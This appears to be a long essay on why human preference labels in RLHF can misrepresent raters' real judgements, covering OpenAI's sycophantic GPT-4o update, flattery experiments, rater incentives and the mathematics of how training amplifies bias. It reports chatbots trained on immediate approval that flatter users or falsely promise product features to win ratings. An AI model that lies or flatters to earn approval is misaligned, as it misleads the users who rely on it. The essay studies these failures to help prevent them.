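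OpenAI's user test before release also relied on immediate approval, so it couldn't show that such approval was a poor guide. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

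The episode is weaker evidence about individual users. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment and published no figures. It also did not report whether the people who had pressed thumbs-up later changed their minds. The update clearly showed a conflict between users' ratings and OpenAI's guidelines, which discourage flattery. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

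Time spent is another behavioural signal, and developers can collect it without asking anyone anything. It has the same difficulty, because an hour of scrolling looks the same in the usage data whether the person planned it or failed to stop. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a social media study in which people reported every evening for a week whether they regretted their phone use and whether they had spent longer on it than they intended. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared people's behaviour with what they said they preferred. Twitter's algorithm chose posts that it predicted people would engage with, but users did not prefer the political posts it chose.

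### Flattery in experiments

In an experiment, researchers decide who gets flattered, so they can show what OpenAI's account couldn't. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 Americans talk to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. One version of the chatbot endorsed whatever the person had done, and the other condemned it.

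People who talked to the flattering version rated its responses about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by half a point. Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person in a dispute. In these letters, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

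It is unclear whether flattery left these people worse off. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from condemnation making people unusually apologetic. Most of the outcomes were also intentions, which people don't always act on. And Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The evidence of harm is stronger in their other experiments, where people imagined themselves in disputes that an online crowd had already judged, and flattery moved them away from the crowd's verdict.

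In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants either talked about personal matters with a chatbot every other day or were in a control group without one. Those with a flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful than those with a neutral one, felt better afterwards and were more determined to act on the advice. But they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with them.

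In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues contrast these choices with the stated preferences of another group, who rated emotional support and validation as much more important from friends and family than from an AI. The compatibility principle is a reason to be cautious about calling this a say-do gap. Someone can believe that comfort matters more from a friend and still prefer the comforting chatbot when offered three. To find a real gap, the researchers would have had to ask the same people in advance which of the three styles they wanted.

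### Feedback after the outcome

If immediate approval is a poor guide, developers could wait until people know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping assistant. The chatbot sees the details of three products, and the shopper, who can't see them, has a requirement such as a television with 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues score the shopper's decision as follows:

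- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

A shopper who pays $500 when a $400 television would have been enough scores 0.8. If none of the televisions has 8K, an honest chatbot disappoints the shopper, who buys nothing and scores 0. A chatbot that falsely promises 8K pleases the shopper, who buys a television and scores −1. Training on ratings from the end of the conversation rewards the lie, because the rating depends on what the shopper expects and the chatbot can raise those expectations. Ratings given after the shopper learns what the television can do no longer reward the lie.

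Liang and colleagues trained one model on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A language model simulated the shopper during training. Then 200 people tried the finished models and rated them twice, first right after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
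|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had only the immediate ratings would have thought the two models equally good. The purchases were easy to judge in hindsight, though, because the researchers gave people their requirements and one fact determined whether a purchase had succeeded. Advice about a colleague or a career is harder to judge, because no single fact shows whether it worked and its effects may take years to appear.

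The product details were hidden from the shoppers when they gave the first rating. They were not careless or insincere, and closer reading would not have given them the missing information. The later rating therefore reflects information that even a considered judgement could not have used at the time of the first.

### Which side is the real preference?

When people say one thing and do another, their behaviour alone doesn't show which reflects what they want. Many economists would trust the behaviour, because people give something up when they choose but not when they talk. On this view, our amateur writer wants praise, and the talk of frank criticism is self-presentation. But the writer may instead want criticism and give in to praise, as a smoker who wants to quit gives in to a cigarette. Both accounts predict the same evenings with the same chatbot.

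LaPiere's study has the same ambiguity, since either the owners' letters or their service could have misrepresented their attitudes. Owners may have had no objection to Chinese guests but written "no" because local custom required it. Or they may have objected and served the couple only to avoid a scene.

Further evidence can sometimes help decide between explanations. If the writer privately turned on a setting that blocked praise, and kept it on, temptation would become the better explanation. But this would only tell us about one writer and one kind of feedback. It wouldn't show that what people say is generally more trustworthy than what they do.

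People's actions can also conflict with each other. In the shopping experiment, many participants bought a product and then returned it. We trust the return more than the purchase because when they returned the product, they knew whether it met the requirement. The ratings changed for the same reason. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users with false beliefs never learned that they were wrong, so their approval was weak evidence of whether the conversation had helped them.

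Checking a label therefore requires evidence about the response that doesn't depend on the approval being checked. For shopping advice, that might be whether the product fits, and for code, whether the program runs. For the writer, it might be whether the next story is better or whether the writer is still writing a year later. Those two criteria could favour different chatbots, and choosing between the criteria raises the question of whose judgement has authority.

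Outcomes can mislead as well. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people judged the same decision by a surgeon to operate more favourably when the patient survived. A user who followed sound advice but was unlucky may likewise rate it lower. This bad luck averages out over many users, but a single later rating isn't necessarily better than the label it would replace.

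The review *Attitudes and behavior* concluded that the link between what people say and what they do is real, but too weak for answers to serve as "mechanical substitutes" for measures of behaviour. In reward modelling, behaviour can't mechanically replace labels either. Liang and colleagues' results are a good reason to wait for the outcome before judging a chatbot's television recommendations, but they are no reason to discard a rater's label on which of two explanations is clearer, because the rater has just read both and knows which was easier to follow.

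## How human raters differ from survey respondents

Much of the evidence that answers can misrepresent judgements comes from surveys, so its value for reward modelling depends on how closely rating resembles answering a survey. Eckman and colleagues think the resemblance is close. In both cases a person reads something and picks from fixed options, and the results are useful only if the answers are accurate and come from a suitable range of people. But raters do the task for an employer, and the two tasks also differ in what people judge, how often they repeat the task and how the answers are used.

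### Judging something that others can check

Survey respondents mostly report on themselves. If someone tells an interviewer that they favour lower taxes, nobody can look up whether it's true. Respondents also sometimes edit a true answer to avoid revealing sensitive information, as Eckman and colleagues note. A rater who says that response A gives the wrong date has little to hide, and a colleague can read the same response and check. On factual points, labels should therefore be closer to raters' considered judgements than survey answers usually are to respondents'.

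Checking helps much less with opinions, which human feedback often asks for. Raters also usually judge on behalf of a stranger. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that people hired to improve OpenAI's models read real users' ChatGPT prompts. They can check whether code runs, but not what the anonymous user hoped to build.

Even judgements about a text that everyone can read may be hard to check. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three authors, all PhD students, independently labelled 100 texts per study using written instructions. Their agreement was 0.87 for identifying negative campaigning but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

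For one of the harder tasks, the raters rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then relabelled the same texts. Agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of this gain may have come from working on the instructions together or having seen the texts before. But agreement between the humans and most of the recent language models in the study also rose under the new instructions, and neither explanation applies to the models. A rater's judgement can therefore be checked only when the guidelines define what counts as an error.

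### Answering one question hundreds of times

Survey respondents answer many different questions and finish when there are none left, whereas a rater answers the same question about one pair of responses after another, often until they choose to stop. Repetition can tire people, but Eckman and colleagues also cite work suggesting that labellers grow more accurate with practice.

When a "yes" in a survey leads to follow-up questions, some respondents learn to say "no" to save effort, which survey researchers call *motivated misreporting*. A rater has hundreds of chances to discover such a trick, rather than the few that a respondent has. If raters had to write a long explanation only when they chose "much better", they would have a reason to choose "better" instead. Nvidia's project avoided this incentive by asking raters for a short justification whichever response they preferred.

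Repetition also lets a developer measure the habits of individual raters. Suppose a rater chooses the left-hand response in 58% of pairs, although the software shuffles the sides. That would be unremarkable over 20 pairs, but over 500 it would be more than three standard deviations from an even split, which is strong evidence of a habit. If the dataset records who gave each label, the developer can therefore correct for some individual errors that a survey researcher could detect only in groups of respondents.

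### Working for the person who asks

Raters depend on the developer or a contractor for further work, whereas survey respondents can usually stop at any time with little consequence. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, describes complaints about low wages, unpaid training, time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes similar problems with pay among people who labelled toxic text for OpenAI.

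Employers often check raters by placing *gold items*, which are test items with a known answer, among the ordinary ones. Surveys have check questions too, but these might only test whether people are reading, for example by telling them to choose yellow from a list. A gold item also tests whether the rater agrees with whoever wrote the answer.

The threat of losing work gives raters a reason to read carefully, which should reduce satisficing, but also a reason to guess what the employer wants. For example, a rater might find friendly replies more useful but fail three gold items by choosing them. The rater can't tell which of the remaining items are tests, so the safest course is to choose the drier reply every time. That is following instructions if the guidelines ask for dry replies, but if they don't mention tone, the labels now record the rater's prediction of someone else's judgement.

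Raters' written justifications won't necessarily reveal what swayed them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier Nvidia dataset, used a language model to classify the reasons raters gave for their choices. About 90% of the justifications mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines, while 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned similarity to the user's prompt. The paper takes this as a sign that Nvidia's instruction to focus on substance worked. But raters who had read that instruction would know not to write "I liked the friendly tone", even if the tone had swayed them. Labels on pairs of responses that differ only in tone would be better evidence of whether tone affects raters' choices.

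### What a high agreement rate means

Published preference datasets often report how well their raters agreed, commonly using weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which covers Nvidia's ratings of single responses, reports an initial kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness. This rose to 0.706 after Nvidia kept only the three labels in closest agreement out of up to five, and removed the work of raters whom it deemed "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others.

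For the later comparison data, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890. They attribute this to strict recruitment, quality control, and the removal of outlying labels and pairs with large disagreements.

Removing outlying labels could produce such a figure by itself. Suppose five people label each pair by picking at random from Nvidia's six preference options, scored from −3 to 3. At least three of them will always favour the same response, and those three people's scores can't differ by more than two points, so Nvidia's rule would discard none of the pairs. If one keeps the three closest labels for each pair, weighted kappa for these random labels is about 0.89.

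Agreement after filtering is very weak evidence of how well the raters agreed, and the initial agreement of 0.465 from the earlier project is much more informative. Some pairs had only three or four raters, though, which leaves less room for selection. Nvidia's labels are also clearly not random, because reward models trained on them do well on separate benchmarks.

Other projects screen raters before labelling begins. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people compared long research reports. To join, each had to match at least 80% of the gold labels and pass a debrief with the lead annotator. According to the guidelines, this was meant to align how people interpreted four criteria, not to impose one aesthetic preference. That distinction is hard to maintain when raters give only an overall choice, because someone who understands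 the criteria but weighs them differently can fail in the same way as someone who misunderstands them.

A test like this can substantially change the pool. Suppose half the applicants would agree with the developers on 90% of pairs and the other half on 70%, and each takes a test of 20 gold items with a pass mark of 16. About 96% of the first group would pass but only 24% of the second, so the first group would make up 80% of the raters, up from 50% of the applicants.

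Testing raters against gold answers selects for knowledge and care if the answers are facts, and the labels improve. When the answers are matters of taste, the raters who pass are those who share the developers' taste. Each label may still faithfully express its rater's judgement, but the raters' agreement is no longer independent evidence that the developers were right. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that testing people against the designers' own labels treats them as extensions of the designers.

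### Raters who ask a chatbot

Comparing two long responses takes much more work than answering a question about oneself, so raters have a strong incentive to use a chatbot. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that multiple contractors lost their jobs for doing so. According to *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026), internal rules ban ChatGPT, Grammarly and even AI detectors from evaluation tasks. These reports show that raters sometimes use AI, but not how often, because they cover only raters who were caught.

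Estimates of how many online survey responses are AI-assisted vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people and found that under 10% of responses on Prolific were AI-assisted, compared with over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. The paper presents this figure as an illustration rather than a finding, and people can copy a question for reasons other than using AI, such as translating it.

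Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, gives a much lower figure. The company tested 5,200 participants on ten platforms and detected AI agents in at most 1% of cases, except on Mechanical Turk. Prolific has a commercial interest in this result, and it counted only agents that complete a survey by themselves, not people who paste a question into a chatbot. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) also finds that AI assistance is rare, but that AI-assisted submissions are routinely approved.

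AI use is hard to detect even in answers that run to whole paragraphs. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. The most common clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast completion, and only five of the 44 had used automated detectors. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from AI-assisted ones. Ordinary quality checks don't solve the problem either. When Bradley's team put real AI agents through its survey, the agents scored at or above the human average on nearly every measure of quality.

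The most promising methods for detecting chatbot use rely on *paradata*, which are records of how someone answered. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* flagged participants who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. This works poorly for preference labels, because the label is a click. A rater can ask a chatbot which response is better, click the one it names and type a justification by hand, and the keystrokes would look normal. A rater who chooses honestly but uses a chatbot to tidy up the justification would appear to have cheated.

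*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* may provide better figures. This registered trial has about 3,000 participants, includes data labelling among its tasks, and runs until the end of December 2026.

AI advice can change labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled text for subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who got suggestions were no faster, but they were more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. They saw the suggestions openly and could reject them. A rater who secretly asks a chatbot to save time will probably defer to it more.

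The resulting labels aren't necessarily worse. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowdworkers and found that recent language models agreed with the PhD students more than the crowdworkers did. A crowdworker who passed the work to a good model might therefore look like a better rater and would be more likely to pass screening with gold items. But the label would express the model's assessment, not the rater's. If many raters asked the same model, they would also share its mistakes, and adding more raters would no longer average them out. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of similar models, which could bias the labels of raters who use it to compare chatbots.

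### Estimating a population or training a predictor

A survey estimates something about a population, such as the share of American adults without health insurance. Eckman and colleagues point out that surveying people in doctors' waiting rooms would bias this estimate, because they are more likely to be insured. Preference labels are instead used to train a model to predict labels for responses nobody has rated, so it matters less whether the raters of any one pair mirror the population. Eckman and colleagues still think the whole dataset should represent the population's views.

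Selection can also cause problems here. In their example, a cyclist who is fed up with cars in bike lanes may be more eager than most people to label photographs of possible violations, and quicker to see a violation in them. The labels match the cyclist's judgement, but the model may learn too much from people like the cyclist. Survey researchers usually correct for this by giving under-represented groups more weight, which works only if the project has recorded the relevant traits.

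Training a predictor changes which errors matter. Random errors matter less in reward modelling than in a survey that needs an accurate answer to every question, because they largely cancel across thousands of pairs. Errors that correlate with a feature of the response do more damage than they would in a survey. A badly worded survey question distorts the estimate for that question, whereas if raters favour length in a few thousand pairs, the reward model learns to favour length in every response it scores.

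### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

The largest difference comes after the reward model is finished, when a developer trains a policy to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. By contrast, a poll that puts support for a law at 55% when the true figure is 50% stays five points off however many people read it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model more sycophantic, by which they mean more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In one of their examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." One possible reply agrees, and another explains that muscle can't turn into fat.

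Let A be 1 for a reply that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects them. The best policy, as before, reweights the starting model's replies by e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ the penalty weight. Shapira and colleagues show that the share of agreeing replies then changes by exactly

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/τ)) / average of e^(r/τ)

where the covariance and the average are both over replies from the starting model. The covariance is positive when agreeing replies tend to get larger multipliers than correcting ones. So training makes the model more sycophantic on this prompt if, and only if, that covariance is positive.

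Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and raters choose agreement over correction by 55 to 45. As in the earlier example of a 55 to 45 split, the favoured reply gains a reward advantage of about 0.2. With τ = 0.1, its multiplier is e², or 7.39, against 1 for a correcting reply. Then

- the average multiplier is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.92
- the covariance is 0.3 × 7.39 − 0.3 × 2.92 = 1.34
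- the change in agreement is 1.34 / 2.92 = 0.46

The policy therefore agrees with the false belief 76% of the time, up from 30%. The raters' slight lean is the same in every row of the table below, and only the strength of the penalty changes.

| Penalty weight τ | Multiplier for agreeing replies | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |
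| 0.05 | 54.6 | 96% |

Optimisation also enlarges a lean in the right direction. If the raters had favoured the correction by 55 to 45, training with τ = 0.1 would have cut agreement with the false belief from 30% to about 5%. The result also depends on the starting model. Under the original lean, a model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would end up at 7%, because this kind of training can only reweight replies that the model already produces.

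When the penalty is strong, sycophancy rises if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. With a weaker penalty, rare replies with very high rewards can reverse this result. Suppose every agreeing reply earns 1, while nine in ten correcting replies earn 0 and the tenth, an unusually clear one, earns 5. Agreeing replies then average 1 and correcting replies 0.5. At τ = 5, training slightly favours agreement. At τ = 1, the clear correction's multiplier is so large that training heavily favours correction.

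### Tracing the bias back to the raters

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply, then average over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, this average equals the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting replies. If the model fits badly, a positive average guarantees a positive gap only when it is large enough to outweigh the misfit.

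The share of comparisons that agreeing replies win doesn't determine whether training makes a policy more sycophantic. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is absurd. The agreeing reply wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), because the strong preference against it in the tenth pair outweighs the weak preference for it in the other nine. With a strong penalty, training would then make the policy slightly less sycophantic.

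Raters might favour replies that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as happens with thumbs-up buttons. If they are right, strangers hired as raters are less likely to share the user's mistake, which partly makes up for their not knowing what the user wanted. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly.

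Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They used trivia and factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Three public reward models scored the replies, and on roughly 30–40% of prompts the agreeing ones scored higher on average. The researchers also used a reward model to select the highest-scoring of several replies from a language model. With more candidates, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

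The reward models therefore scored the truthful reply higher on most prompts. The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style, because the two sets of replies came from separate instructions and the agreeing ones may have sounded more encouraging. The reward models were small, with up to about 7 billion parameters, and larger private ones may behave differently. The experiment also started from reward scores, not human labels, so it did not test the link from raters to rewards, which rests on the mathematics.

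Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of replies that agree with a false belief. In the muscle example, this amount is 0.2, equal to the advantage that the raters' lean created. The correction would keep agreement at the starting model's rate of 30%, without reducing the sycophancy already there. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

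The formula applies to any reward, whether or not a bias produced it. If raters read everything carefully and still preferred agreement by 55 to 45, training would enlarge that preference as much as it would a bias of the same size. Optimisation therefore makes it more serious to mistake a bias for a judgement, but it doesn't help a developer tell them apart.

### Could stress change what raters prefer?

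A bias caused by working conditions would be especially hard to notice, because everyone on the project might share it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material shifts what raters prefer. They suggest that raters under strain may favour replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally and are slow to offer practical help.

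This hypothesis is based on reports of strain among content moderators and safety labellers, not on direct evidence from preference raters, who sometimes work for the same contractors. Raters might carry strain over from earlier safety work, or develop it while comparing responses to prompts about abuse or self-harm.

Even a modest effect of strain on raters' choices could matter. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating reply by δ, the overall rate of choosing it rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a pair that would have split 50 to 50 splits 53 to 47. This gives the validating reply a reward advantage of 0.12. With τ = 0.1, a policy that began by writing the two replies equally often would then write the validating one 77% of the time. These values of f and δ are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

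Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift, and it would add less information than hiring the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and labels within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

1. The longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
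2. Affected models show the pattern most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones.
4. When users are in distress, affected models devote more of their replies to validation and less to redirecting them towards help.
5. On borderline safety prompts, such as mentions of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often than a stock refusal.

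Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The others concern the finished models, where many causes could produce the same pattern. For example, a company might deliberately train its chatbot to comfort grieving users and answer factual questions plainly. The second prediction would then hold even if the raters were calm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their hypothesis with a model that becomes equally warm on every kind of prompt, but few developers would aim for that. They accept that their planned pilot study, which compares three training stages of one public model, can test their measures of emotional style but not whether strained raters caused that style.

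The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time after allowing for changes in topic, guidelines and the models under comparison. A developer could test this fairly easily by showing the same pairs of replies to emotional prompts to some raters at the start of a shift and to others at the end, then checking whether raters choose the validating reply more often after a day of distressing prompts than after a day of prompts about recipes.

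## Whether labels alone can reveal the judgement behind them

A label looks the same whatever caused it, so detecting the effects of strain would take an experiment. The same is true of every error described so far. Suppose 56% of labels favour A, the short response that finds the mistake in a user's code, over B, the longer one that misses it. At least three explanations of the raters' behaviour fit that figure.

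| How the raters answered | Careful answers for A | Observed rate for A | A's lead from careful answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of answers go to B because it is longer | 80% | 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56 | 1.39 |
| Half of all answers are coin flips | 62% | 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Everyone answers carefully | 56% | 0.56 | 0.24 |

A reward model trained on the recorded labels learns a lead of 0.24 in all three cases. Even which response raters prefer is uncertain. If 20% of labels go to A because it appears first, and careful raters choose A only 45% of the time in the remaining 80%, A still gets 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.45, or 56%, of the labels.

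### What unlimited labels would settle

A quantity is *identifiable* if the available kind of data, in unlimited supply, would single out one value for it. The observed rate is identifiable, since enough labels will pin it down as exactly as anyone likes. The careful rate is not. Write q for the careful rate, s for the share of shortcuts and c for the chance that a shortcut leads to A:

observed rate = (1 − s) × q + s × c

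This is one equation with three unknowns. A million more labels would make the left side more precise, but the unknowns on the right would remain undetermined.

The labels still narrow the possibilities if the developer can put a limit on s. If at most 30% of answers are shortcuts, the careful rate lies between 37% and 80%. If at most 10% are, it lies between 51% and 62%. With a 56% split, most careful raters must favour A as long as shortcuts make up less than 12% of answers. So a developer needs some evidence about the error rate from outside the labels, but not always its exact value.

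Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a related result about raters with no preference. They consider anonymous labels from people who have to choose A or B, and assume that anyone without a preference flips a fair coin. The labels then determine only the average preference. If 56% of the labels favour A, the share of answers that are coin flips could be anything from zero to 88%, because 12% real choices for A plus half of 88% also makes 56%. The fair coin is the favourable case, because under a rule like Nvidia's, which sends ties to the shorter response, the labels no longer determine even the average preference.

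When raters differ, pairwise labels can fail to reveal their rankings even if every pair is labelled. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50. The splits are the same if half rank them B, A, C and the rest C, A, B, although everyone now puts A in the middle instead of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise labels can't identify how preferences vary across raters, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

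### Any reward fits any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do, has a more general version of this problem. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns it into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. For a rater, the reward function corresponds to the latent judgement and the planner to the response model.

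"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function together, and find that it doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are always among the simplest. Applied to a rater, they are:

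- The rater has no preferences and would have given these labels anyway.
- The rater values exactly what they clicked on, and never makes a mistake.
- The rater dislikes exactly what they clicked on, and always picks the worse option.

The three absurd explanations are simple because any complete explanation of the rater, including the sensible one, already contains the rater's behaviour, which can be computed by applying the planner to the reward function. A few extra lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the three, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest complete explanation.

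The same trick can reverse the sensible explanation, so that the rater wants the opposite of what we think and consistently acts against their own preferences. Reversing both the preferences and how the rater acts on them also takes only a few lines, so we can't use simplicity to tell a plausible set of preferences from its exact negation.

Mindermann and Armstrong go further and conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that human biases have specific sizes, which a full description would have to include. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational. These arguments are reasonable but don't prove the conjecture. The theorem also depends on using a "reasonable" programming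 language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

A rater's labels count as behaviour, because a screen with two responses is a situation and a click is an action. The proofs concern people who always do the same thing in the same situation, but the first theorem extends easily to probabilities. One can assume a response model that gives A 56% of the labels whatever the raters think, so the ambiguity remains even with unlimited labels on every possible pair.

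Besides the labels, developers know that raters are instructed to choose the better response and that most try to do so. This is enough to dismiss the possibility of a rater who always picks the worse response, but not to work out how many raters default to the longer one. Mindermann and Armstrong call such background beliefs *normative assumptions*, and point out that people must share some of them, because they often agree about when somebody else has made a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that, given a small set of these assumptions, the rest could be learned from data.

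The theorem also does not justify taking labels at face value, because one of the absurd explanations is that raters value exactly what they clicked on.

### When the assumed rater is slightly wrong

Every developer has to assume something about raters, and the assumption will never be exactly right. Steinhardt and Evans explain why a bad assumption can still predict behaviour well. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model that wrongly assumes the person enjoys boring tasks still predicts 99% of the days correctly.

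In another example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and puts it off until the end. After six days, a model that treats her as rational apart from random slips infers with very high confidence that she doesn't care about the work. A model that allows for procrastination never infers this from the same choices.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how much a small error in the assumed human model can distort the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and assumed behaviour, which is zero when the two match. They find that no error is small enough to be safe in every case. For any set of observed actions and any tolerance, there could be a person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the assumed model, but whose inferred reward has a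 squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

The construction is contrived. In the example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The real person behaves as the analyst's model assumes, except that with one unusual set of preferences they would be very strongly drawn to a tiny band around the number the analyst observed. The band is so narrow that their overall behaviour barely changes. But a number inside it is strong evidence of the unusual preferences, and the analyst's model doesn't account for this evidence at all. The theorem requires a continuous range of actions, so it doesn't directly cover a choice between two buttons.

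The good news requires *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, when one plots the log-probability of an observed action against the reward parameters, the curve must have a single peak and bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, so better models of people reliably make the inferred reward more accurate. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and in a moon-landing game. They recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash, playing the game. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model got closer to how they really played.

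Suppose that, for the pair with the 56% split, 30% of answers default to the longer response, so that A's real lead is 1.39. Bradley-Terry then predicts that 80% of labels favour A, but only 56% do, a divergence of 0.147. Over the relevant range c is 0.16, so the bound on the squared error is 1.84. The actual squared error, (1.39 − 0.24)², is about 1.31.

The bound is correct here, but the developer can't calculate it. If everyone answered carefully, the divergence and the error would both be zero, but the labels would look the same as they do here. Hong and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the correct response model would identify the reward. Their result is a reason to improve response models with outside evidence, but a developer can't use it to judge how good the current model is.

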